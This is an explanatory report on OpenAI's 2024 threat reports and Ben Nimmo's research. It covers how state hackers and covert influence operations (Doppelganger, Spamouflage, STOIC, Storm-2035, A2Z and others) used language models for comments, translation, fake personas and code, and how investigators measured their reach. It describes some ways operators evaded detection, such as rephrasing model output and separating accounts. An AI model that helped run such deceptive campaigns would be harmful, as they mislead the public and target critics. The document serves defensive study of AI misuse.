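# OpenAI's 2024 threat reports and Ben Nimmo's account of AI in influence operations

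## How the reports began: Ben Nimmo, the February 2024 disclosure and the measures used

In 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began publishing reports on how government hackers and covert propagandists used its language models, which produce text and computer code on request. The reports consist mostly of case studies. Each describes a *threat actor*, a person, group or company that investigators track because it runs hostile or deceptive activity. It then explains what the actor asked the models to do and what resulted. OpenAI responds with *disruption*, which means banning the actor's accounts and sharing what it has learned with other companies. A ban may not end the operation, because its members may open new accounts or continue without the models.

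Some of the cases are about hacking. Most are about *influence operations*, deceptive attempts to shift public opinion or politics by people who hide who they are or what they want. The 2024 series came out on four dates:

- 14 February: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), a blog post on five hacking groups, which appeared together with a longer post by Microsoft.
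- 30 May: OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), a 39-page report on five influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel.
- 16 August: OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), a blog post on a single case.
- 9 October: OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), a 54-page report that covers both hackers and propagandists and counts more than 20 disrupted operations and networks since the start of the year.

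The May report lists Ben Nimmo as its sole author, and the October report lists Nimmo and Michael Flossman, whom CyberScoop described as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. The February and August posts name no author. Nimmo joined OpenAI in the same month as the February post, and his authorship of later reports does not establish that he wrote it.

### Ben Nimmo

Nimmo was a reporter in the Baltic states before becoming a NATO press officer in 2011, a job in which he saw a constant flow of Russian disinformation. According to an October 2024 profile in the Sun Journal, he turned to influence operations full time after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. He co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and directed investigations at Graphika, a social media research firm, from 2019 to 2021. At Graphika he helped expose a Chinese-language network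 that attacked the Hong Kong protesters through hijacked and fake accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook. Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019) named the network "Spamouflage Dragon" in *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* and judged it prolific but low in impact. Facebook, now Meta, hired him in February 2021 to lead its global threat investigations, and he moved to OpenAI three years later.

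Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) gives Nimmo's title as principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team. According to the Sun Journal, he was one of only a handful of people who worked full time on threat investigations at OpenAI, while companies such as Meta had far larger teams. When he went to Washington in June to brief security officials, he saw that they had printed out his May report and tabbed the key findings. Katrina Mulligan, who led national security policy at OpenAI and went with him, argued that investigators have to practise on clumsy operators to be able to catch sophisticated ones. Her argument helps explain why the company wrote at length about operations that, by its own account, hardly anyone had noticed.

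### The February disclosure

The first case began at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, whose threat intelligence unit tracks more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them working for states, by the digital identities and attack infrastructure they use. Microsoft said in its 14 February post that it had collected information on activity from infrastructure it already associated with known groups, and had passed this to OpenAI so that OpenAI could look for misuse of its platform. OpenAI then closed the accounts it tied to five groups. Microsoft names such groups after weather, with a different word for each country.

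| Group | Country | General type of use |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence) | Research on satellite and radar technology; simple scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Research on think tanks and regional experts; drafts for deceptive emails; reading up on publicly known software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (probably the Revolutionary Guard) | Drafts for deceptive emails; help with app and web code; questions about avoiding detection |
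| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation and messages for approaching targets |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Questions about intelligence agencies and public figures; translation of technical papers; correcting code |

The groups in the February post were hackers. They break into computers, or trick selected people into letting them in, mainly to gather intelligence, and they are not trying to persuade the public. A finding about them therefore does not establish anything about propaganda, even though the February post and the later reports belong to the same series and reach similar-sounding conclusions.

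Microsoft also proposed names for what it had seen, covering nine ways an attacker may use a language model. It wanted to add them to the public catalogues of attackers' techniques kept by MITRE, an American research organisation, so that companies could log the same behaviour under the same name. The nine uses are reconnaissance, writing scripts, developing tools, social engineering (deceiving people into giving up access or information), researching software vulnerabilities, crafting the payload that an attack delivers, evading detection, getting around security features, and planning and preparing resources.

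Nearly every item on that list is a stage of hacking that existed long before chatbots, with "LLM" (large language model) put in front of it. The list therefore shows where AI entered a familiar process, but not how much it helped. It also covers more than what the five groups did, because Microsoft drew on "other potential misuse of AI" as well. Scripting appears in all five of Microsoft's profiles and reconnaissance in four, but tool development, payload crafting, bypassing security features and resource planning appear in none. OpenAI used the same terms for the hacking cases in its October report.

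Both companies were reassuring about how much the models had helped. Microsoft had not yet seen any particularly novel attacks result from the groups' use of AI, and it likened the models to "another productivity tool". It compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to using a search engine. The model declined when the same group asked for code with a possibly malicious purpose.

In the subtitle of its post, OpenAI presents it as a finding that its models offer "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". It bases this on red-team tests that predate the five cases, in which outside cybersecurity experts deliberately tried to put GPT-4, its leading model at the time, to harmful use. The tests found that GPT-4 added little to what attackers could already do with public tools that involve no AI. OpenAI described the five groups' activity as "consistent" with that result.

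The February evidence is weaker than the line under the title suggests. The tests measured how much GPT-4 could help experts, and the account records showed what five groups had asked for. Neither measured whether the groups broke into more systems, or did so faster, than they would have without the model. The cases were also a selection, since Microsoft started from infrastructure it already knew and would have missed a group that kept its ChatGPT use away from that infrastructure. Finally, the groups were new to the technology. Microsoft called their activity "early-stage" and described several of them as exploring. AI may have given hackers nothing new, or they may have only just started to try it, and the evidence is consistent with both.

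### Three kinds of uplift

Analysts of AI misuse often speak of *uplift*, meaning what an actor can achieve with AI that it couldn't without it. OpenAI's 2024 reports use other terms, such as "incremental capabilities", "productivity gains" and "audience engagement or reach". An actor can gain one of these without the others.

*New capability* means that the actor can now do something it had no practical way to do before. A hacking group gains a capability if a model helps it write a kind of malware that it could not write before. *Productivity* means more or better output for the same effort, such as fifty comments in the time that ten used to take, or the same ten with fewer mistakes. *Reach* means a larger real audience. It shows in *authentic engagement*, which is the likes, replies, shares and follows that come from real people outside the operation rather than from its own fake accounts.

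The first two are not always easy to tell apart. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the May report, that the actors had produced more text, with fewer language errors, than the human operators could have managed alone. That is a productivity gain for an operator who already writes passable English. It begins to look like a capability when an operator who knows no French can publish in French, although a hired translator could have supplied it before.

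New capability, productivity and reach also require different evidence. To establish a new capability, an investigator has to compare what the actor did with what it could have done using other tools, the comparison OpenAI's red-team tests made for GPT-4. OpenAI can find evidence of productivity in its own records, which include requests for translation, proofreading or batches of comments, even if it cannot time the people making them. Its records don't show reach, because the operator copies the model's comment to another company's platform, such as Telegram or X, where investigators must find the post and count the reactions.

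Nimmo's May report centers on this gap between output and audience. OpenAI wrote there that it was important "to distinguish between effort and effect". The company accepted that AI had made the propagandists more productive, but denied that AI had meaningfully enlarged their audiences. In the October report, OpenAI said it had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in actors' ability to create substantially new malware or build viral audiences, but did not deny that AI had made them more productive.

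### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI judged the reach of influence operations using a scale that Nimmo had devised while at Graphika. He published it in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020), then revised and illustrated it in a chapter for the Carnegie Endowment (2022). The scale is modelled on the one for tropical storms and has six categories, based on how many platforms an operation's content appears on and how many communities see it. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news or other content from a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. Newspapers and celebrities' statements also count as platforms.

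| Category | What puts an operation there | Example from Nimmo's 2022 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repost each other and that no other users repost |
| 2 | Several platforms but no spread beyond the original community, or several communities on a single platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
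| 3 | Several platforms, with several communities sharing the content on each | The "Pizzagate" and "QAnon" conspiracy theories before the mainstream press reported on them |
| 4 | Mainstream media report the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | Celebrities, including politicians, amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
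| 6 | It causes, or credibly threatens to cause, a direct effect on policy, diplomacy or events | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by an operation called Indian Chronicles |

Size alone does not move an operation into a higher category. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category 1 if its posts never spread beyond people who already agree with it. Category 2 includes both content scattered over a dozen websites that nobody visits and content that several real communities read on Instagram. When OpenAI explained the rating in May, it mentioned only the first situation, activity on multiple platforms without a breakout into authentic communities.

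In the Carnegie Endowment chapter, Nimmo wrote that he used the term "potential impact" deliberately, because the scale does not measure an operation's effect on a country's politics. Measuring that would take much larger sets of data and a study after the event. The scale rests on the simpler principle that content can affect only people who see it. A low rating is more informative than a high one, because going unseen is a sign of failure but being seen does not prove success. This suits OpenAI's use of the scale, though the company's reports drop the word "potential" and describe a scale that "assesses the impact" of operations. The scale also assumes that an operation wants a wide audience, and *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* finds it less suited to those that do not.

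An operation's rating can change over time. Nimmo's example is Spamouflage, the network he had helped to expose in 2019. In November 2020 it posted a video with a garbled headline on YouTube, on a Facebook page with no followers, and on Twitter, where accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures shared it among themselves. That video rated Category 2. Another of its videos, about the pandemic in the United States, reached Category 5 when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. The network didn't need more skill or resources to get the higher rating. OpenAI's May report therefore warned that operations with low ratings could still rise if the media, influencers or politicians unknowingly amplified them.

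### Actor, behavior, content

The May report describes each case under the same three headings, followed by an assessment of impact that ends with a Breakout rating. The headings come from Camille François, who was Graphika's chief innovation officer when Nimmo worked there. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, separated three things that debates about disinformation tended to treat as one. The *actor* is whoever knowingly runs the campaign and hides the fact. *Behavior* covers the techniques, from automated accounts to paid engagement, that make a few people look like many. *Content* is what the posts consist of. In her view, American public debate had focused on actors, technology companies on behavior and governments on content, and a response that dealt with only one would fall short.

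The order of the headings also reflects who can see what. Anyone can read and judge a post, but, as François pointed out, the companies whose services an operation uses know far more than outsiders about who is behind it and how it behaves. OpenAI's reports narrow that gap a little. Under "actor" they give the country or company to which OpenAI traced the accounts, and sometimes an attribution by Meta or the FBI. Under "behavior" they describe what the operators asked the models for and where the results appeared. For several cases they also list web domains as *threat indicators*, which other researchers can use to look for the same activity. Outsiders can check the domains and the public posts, but they have to take OpenAI's word for the prompts and the account data.

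In October 2024, OpenAI replaced "content" in the scheme with "completions", the industry's term for the text a model returns, because it could observe that part of an operation directly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses the headings actor, AI activity, non-AI activity and impact, which make it easier to see how much of an operation ran without the models.

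## The May 2024 report: five operations that produced more and reached few

Nimmo's report of 30 May 2024 covers five influence operations whose accounts OpenAI had banned over the previous three months. For each one, he compares everything the operators put out with its effect on real people.

The report measures the operations' effect by publicly visible likes, replies, shares and followers, but it describes their effort mostly through examples. OpenAI published no count of the comments or articles its models wrote, and no estimate of the time they saved. It concluded that the models had not meaningfully increased engagement, but gave no earlier audience figures for comparison. This omission matters little where engagement was close to zero, because AI can't have added much to it.

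| Operation | Who ran it | What the models produced | Where the output went | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Individuals from Russia | Posting code, short comments | Telegram | 1 |
| Doppelganger | People acting for a long-running Russian operation | Comments, translated articles, headlines, Facebook posts | X, the meme site 9GAG, Facebook, its own websites | 2 |
| Spamouflage | A Chinese network that Meta and the FBI tied to law enforcement | Comments, articles, code, research | X, Medium, Blogspot and other blogs | 2 |
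| IUVM | An Iranian media organisation | Articles, headlines, website tags | Its own website | 2 |
| Zero Zeno | STOIC, an Israeli company | Comments, articles, fake biographies | Instagram, Facebook, X, websites | 2 |

Posting on several platforms is enough for Category 2 on Nimmo's scale, and Bad Grammar is in Category 1 because it posted only on Telegram. The difference in the last column therefore does not mean that the other four operations had larger audiences.

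### Bad Grammar

OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024) linked this operation to "individuals from Russia" and did not attribute it to the Russian state. No one had reported on it before. The nickname comes from the faulty English in its posts. The operators built a simple production line for comments on Telegram, the messaging app:

1. They asked a model to debug code that was apparently meant to post on Telegram automatically.
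2. They chose posts on Telegram channels and had the model write replies to them. For English comments they usually specified a *persona*, an invented identity under which an operation posts, and they drew these personas from different demographic groups on both the American left and right. For Russian comments they mostly just gave a theme.
3. They published the replies from at least a dozen Telegram accounts. OpenAI found public comments there that matched text its models had generated.

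Comments in Russian accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption and of betraying their people to the West. Those in English used immigration, economic hardship or the day's news to argue that the United States should stop supporting Ukraine. Sometimes two personas argued opposite sides under the same post, as researchers had seen in earlier Russian operations. After the terrorist attack in Moscow on 22 March, for which Russia detained four Tajik nationals, a new group of accounts began calling for unity between Tajiks and Russians.

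The operators focused on a few targets. In a sample from February, they tried to generate replies to three channels twice as often as to the next ten combined. One of the three posed as a conservative American veteran, but Meta had already traced it to Iran, so part of the Russian operation's effort went into replying to another country's fake persona.

Very few of the comments got any likes or replies. OpenAI also considered whether the network aimed to drown out other people's views, and found that the network's comments were usually a minority of the replies under a post. The operators occasionally generated what looked like private messages, and the text suggests they were writing to a cryptocurrency scammer.

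### Doppelganger

Doppelganger was far better known. It had been imitating the websites of real news outlets since 2022 to weaken support for Ukraine. Meta had publicly attributed it to two Russian companies, which the EU and the US Treasury later sanctioned. In OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024), the company describes four clusters of accounts that worked differently enough to suggest separate teams:

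- One wrote short comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish for X and 9GAG, a site where people share memes.
- One translated articles from Russian into English and French for a Doppelganger website, and wrote comments to promote them.
- One generated and corrected French articles for another of its websites.
- One worked in German, turning material from a third website into posts for a Facebook group and page.

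Users on 9GAG noticed the posts and disliked them. A typical post got 5 to 10 upvotes, mainly from the operation's own accounts, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. Three to five accounts replied to each post with "lol" or "hahaha". Most of these accounts had been created on the same day and engaged with nothing else, and real users often called them bots.

On X, a typical post had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies. If a thousand real people had shared a post, some of them would surely have liked or answered it too. Accounts controlled by one operator produce this pattern if their only task is to share, so OpenAI read the gap as a sign of fake amplification. One post did get three replies, all of which called it a fake.

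These numbers do not cover the websites that the posts on X led to through a chain of redirects. Franklin, Hundley and colleagues at Meta wrote in their *Adversarial Threat Report* (2024) that Doppelganger had stopped sharing links on Facebook and Instagram by April but was still updating its sites often, so the sites might be getting visitors from elsewhere. Neither OpenAI nor Meta published visit counts.

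Meta's team also suggested that an operation might continue for years with so little to show for it because contractors get paid for as long as the client wants the work done. The team had seen Doppelganger break up the words in its Facebook ads to get past Meta's filters, until the text was barely legible, and wondered whether some of the ads served any purpose beyond showing that someone had tried. The operators might even use their own notoriety to justify their budgets. A contractor in that position benefits from producing the work with less effort, whether or not the work has any effect.

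### Spamouflage

Spamouflage is the Chinese network that Nimmo helped expose in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024), Meta had tied it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the FBI had traced some of its activity to a unit of the Ministry of Public Security. OpenAI found a small further sign of this link when one group of accounts generated praise for a visit by the minister of public security to Uzbekistan, a subject the network was not known to have covered before.

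In April 2024 the operators staged a conversation on X about Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident. One account posted a critical comment in English, and other accounts replied with ten more. The operators had used the models to generate all of the comments. Every account belonged to the network, and OpenAI saw no replies from real people.

Such scenes were a minority of what the network published. Many of the accounts that posted AI text on X and Medium posted a larger volume of material that seemed to be human work, recognisable in English by its unidiomatic phrasing. They posted this material both before and after the AI text, so the operators had not replaced their writers. The operators also used the models for office work, such as summarising posts by critics of the Chinese government and finding out how to apply for developer accounts on social media.

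None of the blogs, articles or accounts that OpenAI examined had many followers or reactions from real people. For some posts, the only recorded views came from OpenAI's own investigators. Researchers had followed the network for five years and had very rarely seen it reach a real audience, so this case allows something close to a before-and-after comparison.

However, audience size is a poor measure of some of what Spamouflage did. In 2023 its operators used a model to debug code for the design of a website that published personal information about Chinese critics living abroad and called them traitors. People wrote the site's content without OpenAI's models. A page like that can frighten the person it names even if almost nobody else reads it. Spamouflage also continued to target individuals after the bans. Global Affairs Canada's *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects second 'Spamouflage'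 campaign targeting Canada-based Chinese-language commentators* (2025) described a more extensive version of a campaign that the ministry first reported in 2023.

### IUVM

The International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) is an Iranian organisation. Reuters exposed it in 2018, and the FBI seized its web domains in 2020. It used OpenAI's models to write and proofread long articles in English and French, along with headlines and the tags that classify articles on a website. OpenAI's *IUVM* (2024) found that the operators generally created articles the day before publication and tags immediately before, probably by an automated process. The articles praised Iran and the Palestinians and attacked Israel and the United States.

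On 23 May 2024, IUVM had 10 followers on TikTok, 76 on VKontakte and 274 on Odnoklassniki, both Russian social networks. Social media companies had shrunk its presence through repeated removals before OpenAI acted, so the low numbers reflect years of takedowns as well as a lack of interest. They also exclude people who read the articles on IUVM's website.

IUVM appeared again in *Iranian influence nexus* (2025), in which OpenAI reported banning an account used to write articles for both IUVM and another Iranian operation. Analysts had treated the two operations as separate. The account's operator seems to have rephrased the model's text before publishing it, possibly to avoid detection. OpenAI placed the activity at the low end of Category 2.

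### Zero Zeno

Outside researchers had described much of the Israeli operation before OpenAI named anyone. In February 2024, Marc Owen Jones, an open-source researcher, reported on a network of fake X accounts that attacked UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The Israeli watchdog FakeReporter and the newspaper Haaretz also investigated it. While tracking the network, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) found a supposed Canadian nonprofit that warned of radical Islam. In *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* (2024), DFRLab counted at least 50 Facebook accounts, 18 on Instagram and more than 100 on X that promoted the nonprofit, often in identical words.

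DFRLab could not establish who was behind the accounts. Meta started its own inquiry after reading the lab's work, and both Meta and OpenAI traced the accounts to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. FakeReporter then found independent evidence in the public source code of the operation's websites, which mentioned STOIC's domain and a user whose name resembled a co-founder's, according to Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024).

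OpenAI nicknamed the operation Zero Zeno, after the founder of Stoic philosophy and the amount of engagement it received. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), STOIC used the models to write web articles and comments, and to invent personas with biographies to fit a given age, gender and location. It applied them to one subject after another:

- UNRWA and the war in Gaza
- Muslims in Canada
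- pro-Palestinian protests at American universities
- Qatar's investments in the United States
- the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, which it praised in Hebrew
- India's elections, in which it attacked the ruling BJP and supported the opposition Congress party

OpenAI stopped some of the Indian activity less than 24 hours after it began, and found signs that the firm was preparing a campaign for Ghana. Accounts that had posted about Canada while posing as worried Canadians would switch to India or the Histadrut. This didn't fit their personas, but it makes sense for a firm that sells campaigns.

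OpenAI did not name a client. A New York Times investigation, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024), found that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the American campaign and allotted about $2 million to it. The Times relied on documents and on current and former ministry officials. The ministry denied involvement.

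This operation's audience is harder to count than those of the other four. Meta found about 500 accounts following the operation's Facebook pages, fewer than 100 in its one group and about 2,000 following its Instagram accounts. FakeReporter counted more than 40,000 followers across Facebook, Instagram and X. Much of the difference may be bots, since Franklin and colleagues found that the operation appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Even Meta's smaller count may include fakes. OpenAI warned that its own findings were incomplete because Meta and X had closed many of the accounts before it looked.

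The limited evidence of how real people reacted to STOIC's operation is unfavorable. Facebook users often replied to its comments by calling them propaganda. Many of the comments were unrelated to the posts they appeared under. One complained about Qatar "buying up" America below a post about Donald Trump's taste in music. The operation's YouTube channel for Canada had one video, with no views.

A later study supports the low rating for the Qatar campaign. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) identified more than fifty further accounts that may have belonged to the same operation. Between April and May 2024, their two main hashtags got 289 and 66 mentions across all of X. Forty-three of the accounts last posted on 28 May, the day before Meta published its findings.

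### What the operators gained, and where they slipped

Operators wanted better text, more of it, or both. IUVM is the clearest example of an operation seeking better text, since it produced long articles in languages its staff may not have written well. Bad Grammar and Zero Zeno produced short comments in bulk, while Spamouflage and Doppelganger sought both quality and quantity. Much of the rest was routine work that would have been harmless in another setting, such as changing double quotation marks to single ones in a list.

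All five operations combined AI text with older material. Doppelganger put newly generated comments next to memes that were years old, and STOIC's accounts used profile pictures made with an earlier kind of AI that anyone could download for free. Nimmo told NPR that the operators still produced their own material but now used AI text alongside it (*In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China*, carried by Michigan Public, 2024).

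Spamouflage and STOIC both used language models to fake engagement, answering their own posts from other accounts. This would seem to be the most useful thing a model can do for an operation with no audience, since a staged discussion needs several distinct voices and a model can produce ten in a minute. But the discussion only helps if real people come across it and believe it, and OpenAI saw little sign that anyone did. STOIC also undercut this advantage by giving several accounts the same profile picture, and sometimes two accounts with the same face replied to the same post.

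The models refused to make cartoons of European politicians for Doppelganger's operators or to give STOIC personal information about people who had commented on the Histadrut. These refusals limited what the operators could make but did not stop the campaigns. A model can recognise a politician's name in a request for a picture, but a request to proofread a French article contains much less evidence of deception, because the deception lies in who publishes the article and under what name.

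Bad Grammar posted Telegram comments that contained the model's refusal to write them, and IUVM once published a list of tags that began with the model's reply to the request. Mistakes like these come from automation or from staff who did not read what they were posting, and they show readers that a machine wrote the text. Other mistakes were of a kind that predates AI. Doppelganger attached a comment about Ukraine to a video about Gaza and posted it in 9GAG's section on motor vehicles, where it got 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes. It also restricted its websites to readers in the target country, but then made some of its English, German and Polish articles available only in France.

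### "Evolution, not revolution"

The May report sums up these findings as "evolution, not revolution", and Nimmo used almost the same words when he briefed reporters. The operators were doing what propagandists had done for years, such as flooding comment sections, translating articles and inventing supporters, and AI made parts of that work faster or more fluent. Nimmo also indicated at the briefing that a bigger change might involve chatbots holding long conversations with chosen individuals to win them over, or using large amounts of personal data to tailor messages to each reader. Researchers had warned of both uses. OpenAI had found neither, De Vynck reported in *OpenAI finds Russians, Chinese used its tech for propaganda campaigns*, though Nimmo did not rule out seeing them in future.

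Nimmo attributed the small audiences to poor distribution. Even a convincing comment has to come from an account that people follow or appear where they will see and believe it, and it competes with everything real users post. None of the five operations had solved that problem before they started using AI, and better text did not solve it.

Nimmo cautioned that OpenAI could describe only the operations it had found, and that others might have been using its models unnoticed. "What you have is what we've got so far," he told Axios. He also warned against complacency, because operations that had failed for years could suddenly break out if nobody was looking for them. Making posts easier to produce matters even when nearly all of them fail, since each additional post is another chance to reach a wide audience.

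## The October 2024 update: where AI fits in an operation, and what depending on it costs

By October 2024, OpenAI had enough cases to compare how different hackers and propagandists used AI in their operations. In its update of 9 October, OpenAI concluded that they most often used its models in an intermediate phase, after they had internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they released finished products such as posts or malware. The update has eleven case studies, three about hacking and eight about influence operations, spam and other deception.

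Each kind of company sees a different part of an operation. Email and internet providers, which OpenAI calls "upstream", may see someone register an address without learning what it is for. Social media companies, which it calls "downstream", see the post but not the instructions that produced it. An AI company can read those instructions, and if one team is preparing material for several platforms, the company may see all of that material in one place.

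However, OpenAI's evidence comes only from its own service. A language model produces text and code, so OpenAI was always likely to find people using it at the stage when they write text and code. Some cases also fall outside the middle phase. Hackers used ChatGPT to look up possible targets, which comes at the start of an attack, and a spam network apparently used it to answer private messages, which is part of delivery.

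### Storm-2035: from websites to an older Iranian network

The clearest example of what an AI company can add began with a discovery by Microsoft. *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations*, which Microsoft published on 9 August 2024, described four websites that posed as American news outlets and named the network behind them Storm-2035. One site, Nio Thinker, courted liberals and called Donald Trump a "raving mad litigiosaur". Another, Savannah Time, claimed to be a conservative local paper. Microsoft found signs that the operators used AI tools to rephrase articles stolen from real US publications. It considered the sites part of a campaign that had run since at least 2020 and included more than a dozen fake outlets in four languages, but it had not seen much promotion of the sites on social media.

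Starting from Microsoft's findings, OpenAI found and banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that had produced articles, typically 700 to 900 words long, for five websites. The same accounts had also produced short comments in English and Spanish, some of which were other people's posts reworded by the model. OpenAI traced these comments to a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. The X accounts included supporters of each main US presidential candidate, and the Instagram account posed as a supporter of Scottish independence.

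OpenAI passed this information to other companies, including Meta. A Meta spokesperson linked the Instagram account to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, according to Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024). Nobody had publicly connected that campaign with Storm-2035 before. Nimmo already knew about the network behind it because he was at Meta when the company removed it and had briefed reporters on it, as Gulf News' *Facebook parent Meta removes network of fake accounts linked to Iran* shows.

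The October update gets two dates wrong. It puts OpenAI's ban in "late August", but OpenAI had announced on 16 August that it had made the ban that week. The update also dates Meta's takedown to December 2022, though another passage calls Meta's case a 2021 campaign. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024), a separate web version of the case study, repeats the 2022 date. Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) shows that Meta removed the network of eight Facebook and 126 Instagram accounts in December 2021. The errors don't weaken the link between the two operations, but the correct date of the ban shows that OpenAI acted about a week after Microsoft published.

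Most of Storm-2035's posts got few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone was sharing its articles on social media. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 2. "We all need to stay alert, but stay calm," Nimmo told reporters. One of the operators asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iranian operations were more effective than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI never found the article online. The request recalls the suspicion among Meta's investigators that Doppelganger's contractors used their notoriety to justify their budgets.

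The operators came back in 2025. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes Persian-speaking users who generated about a dozen tweets at a time, which typically got 150 to 350 views and no reactions. This time they posted only on X, and OpenAI thought they had tried harder to keep different lines of work separate. They may have learned from 2024, when using the same ChatGPT accounts for websites and social media let OpenAI connect the two. An AI company's view from the middle of an operation is less useful when the operators separate their accounts.

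### A2Z: more output, and more to lose

The operation OpenAI called A2Z tried to use AI for nearly everything, while Storm-2035 used it for parts of its work. OpenAI discovered A2Z through its own investigation, traced it to the United States and thought it might be a commercial service because it covered so many unrelated subjects. The name refers to both its frequent praise of Azerbaijan and its use of AI from start to finish.

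The operators reached the models through OpenAI's API, an interface that lets a customer's own software send requests. They used the models to:

1. manage fake personas and write their biographies
2. analyse posts and comments by other people
3. draft replies
4. proofread the replies before posting them on X or Facebook.

The replies came in at least eleven languages, including Armenian, Persian and Polish. Many defended Azerbaijan's government, sometimes in response to criticism of its human rights record. Other personas recommended the United Arab Emirates to investors, posed as American liberals to attack Trump, or supported the National Rally in France.

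OpenAI sampled about 150 accounts and believed there were probably hundreds. It judged that an operation of this size would once have needed a large team of "trolls", people who post under false identities, with the wages and risk of leaks that would involve. OpenAI did not estimate how many people A2Z employed or how many more it would have needed without AI. But a small team without AI would struggle to write, check and post replies in eleven languages from 150 accounts, so the case is good evidence of a large productivity gain.

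The gain in audience was much smaller. The most popular account that OpenAI found on X had 222 followers, and most had around 20. On Facebook, the most popular post got 36 reactions, and a typical post got between zero and five. But A2Z got replies from real people, which the May operations rarely did. OpenAI's *Operation "A2Z"* (2024) reproduces a Turkish exchange about Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, in which two users argued with a fake account and the account answered them. Some people replied only to contradict A2Z, but they were still conversing with a persona whose lines came from a model. OpenAI put A2Z at the top of Category 2, at risk of reaching Category 3, and wrote of the "increased capability" that AI can give operators, which is in some tension with the update's general finding of limited gains.

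OpenAI banned A2Z in early June, shortly before the European Parliament elections. The social media accounts OpenAI had identified then stopped posting throughout the election periods in the EU, Britain and France, and some resumed in late August. OpenAI says the operators relied on AI at so many steps that the ban disrupted many of them at once. A2Z may have had nobody to take over the work, whereas a team of human writers that loses a translation tool can still write in the languages it knows.

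The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. OpenAI also shared information with other companies, which may have acted against the accounts, and a commercial operator might pause after being discovered. The comparison with Spamouflage adds support, because that network had kept its human writers. But a ban doesn't always silence an operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), part of a Chinese network nicknamed "Nine—emdash Line" kept operating on X after OpenAI had closed its ChatGPT accounts.

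A2Z's dependence on OpenAI was also temporary. When the accounts returned in August, a few of their posts looked AI-written, but OpenAI's models had not generated them. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that the actor behind A2Z was linked to an operation that Anthropic, a rival AI company, had exposed earlier that year. This was apparently the "influence-as-a-service" business in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the only influence operation described there. Its operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, using Anthropic's model, Claude, to write comments and choose whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore a given post.

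Anthropic reported that the accounts had engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, though none of the content went viral. That number measures how widely the operation interacted, not how many people paid attention. If these were the same operators, they responded to losing one model by using another for even more of the work, which left them exposed to a second ban, and Anthropic imposed one. Dependence on AI is a serious weakness for an operation with only one supplier, but less so for one that can switch to another company's model or run a model on its own computers.

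### The other influence and spam cases

| Case | Who ran it, as far as OpenAI could tell | What the operators did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian "troll" hoax | Someone probably in the United States | Picked arguments on X, then posted a fake ChatGPT error message | High 3 |
| Stop News | Apparently a marketing company in Russia | Filled fake news sites for Africa and the UK with articles and images | 3, lowered to 2 in 2025 |
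| A2Z | An actor in the United States, possibly commercial | Ran fake commenters in many languages | High 2 |
| Storm-2035 | An Iranian actor | Wrote articles for fake news sites and comments for X and Instagram | Low 2 |
| Bet Bot | Unknown, working through an Israeli start-up | Chatted about sport on X and sent people gambling links | 2 |
| Rwandan network | Individuals in Rwanda | Posted praise for the ruling party in bulk | Possibly 2 |
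| Corrupt Comment | Unknown | Attacked the late Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation on X | 1 |
| Tort Report | Unknown, writing mainly in Vietnamese | Drafted complaints against independent Vietnamese media on Facebook and YouTube | 1 |

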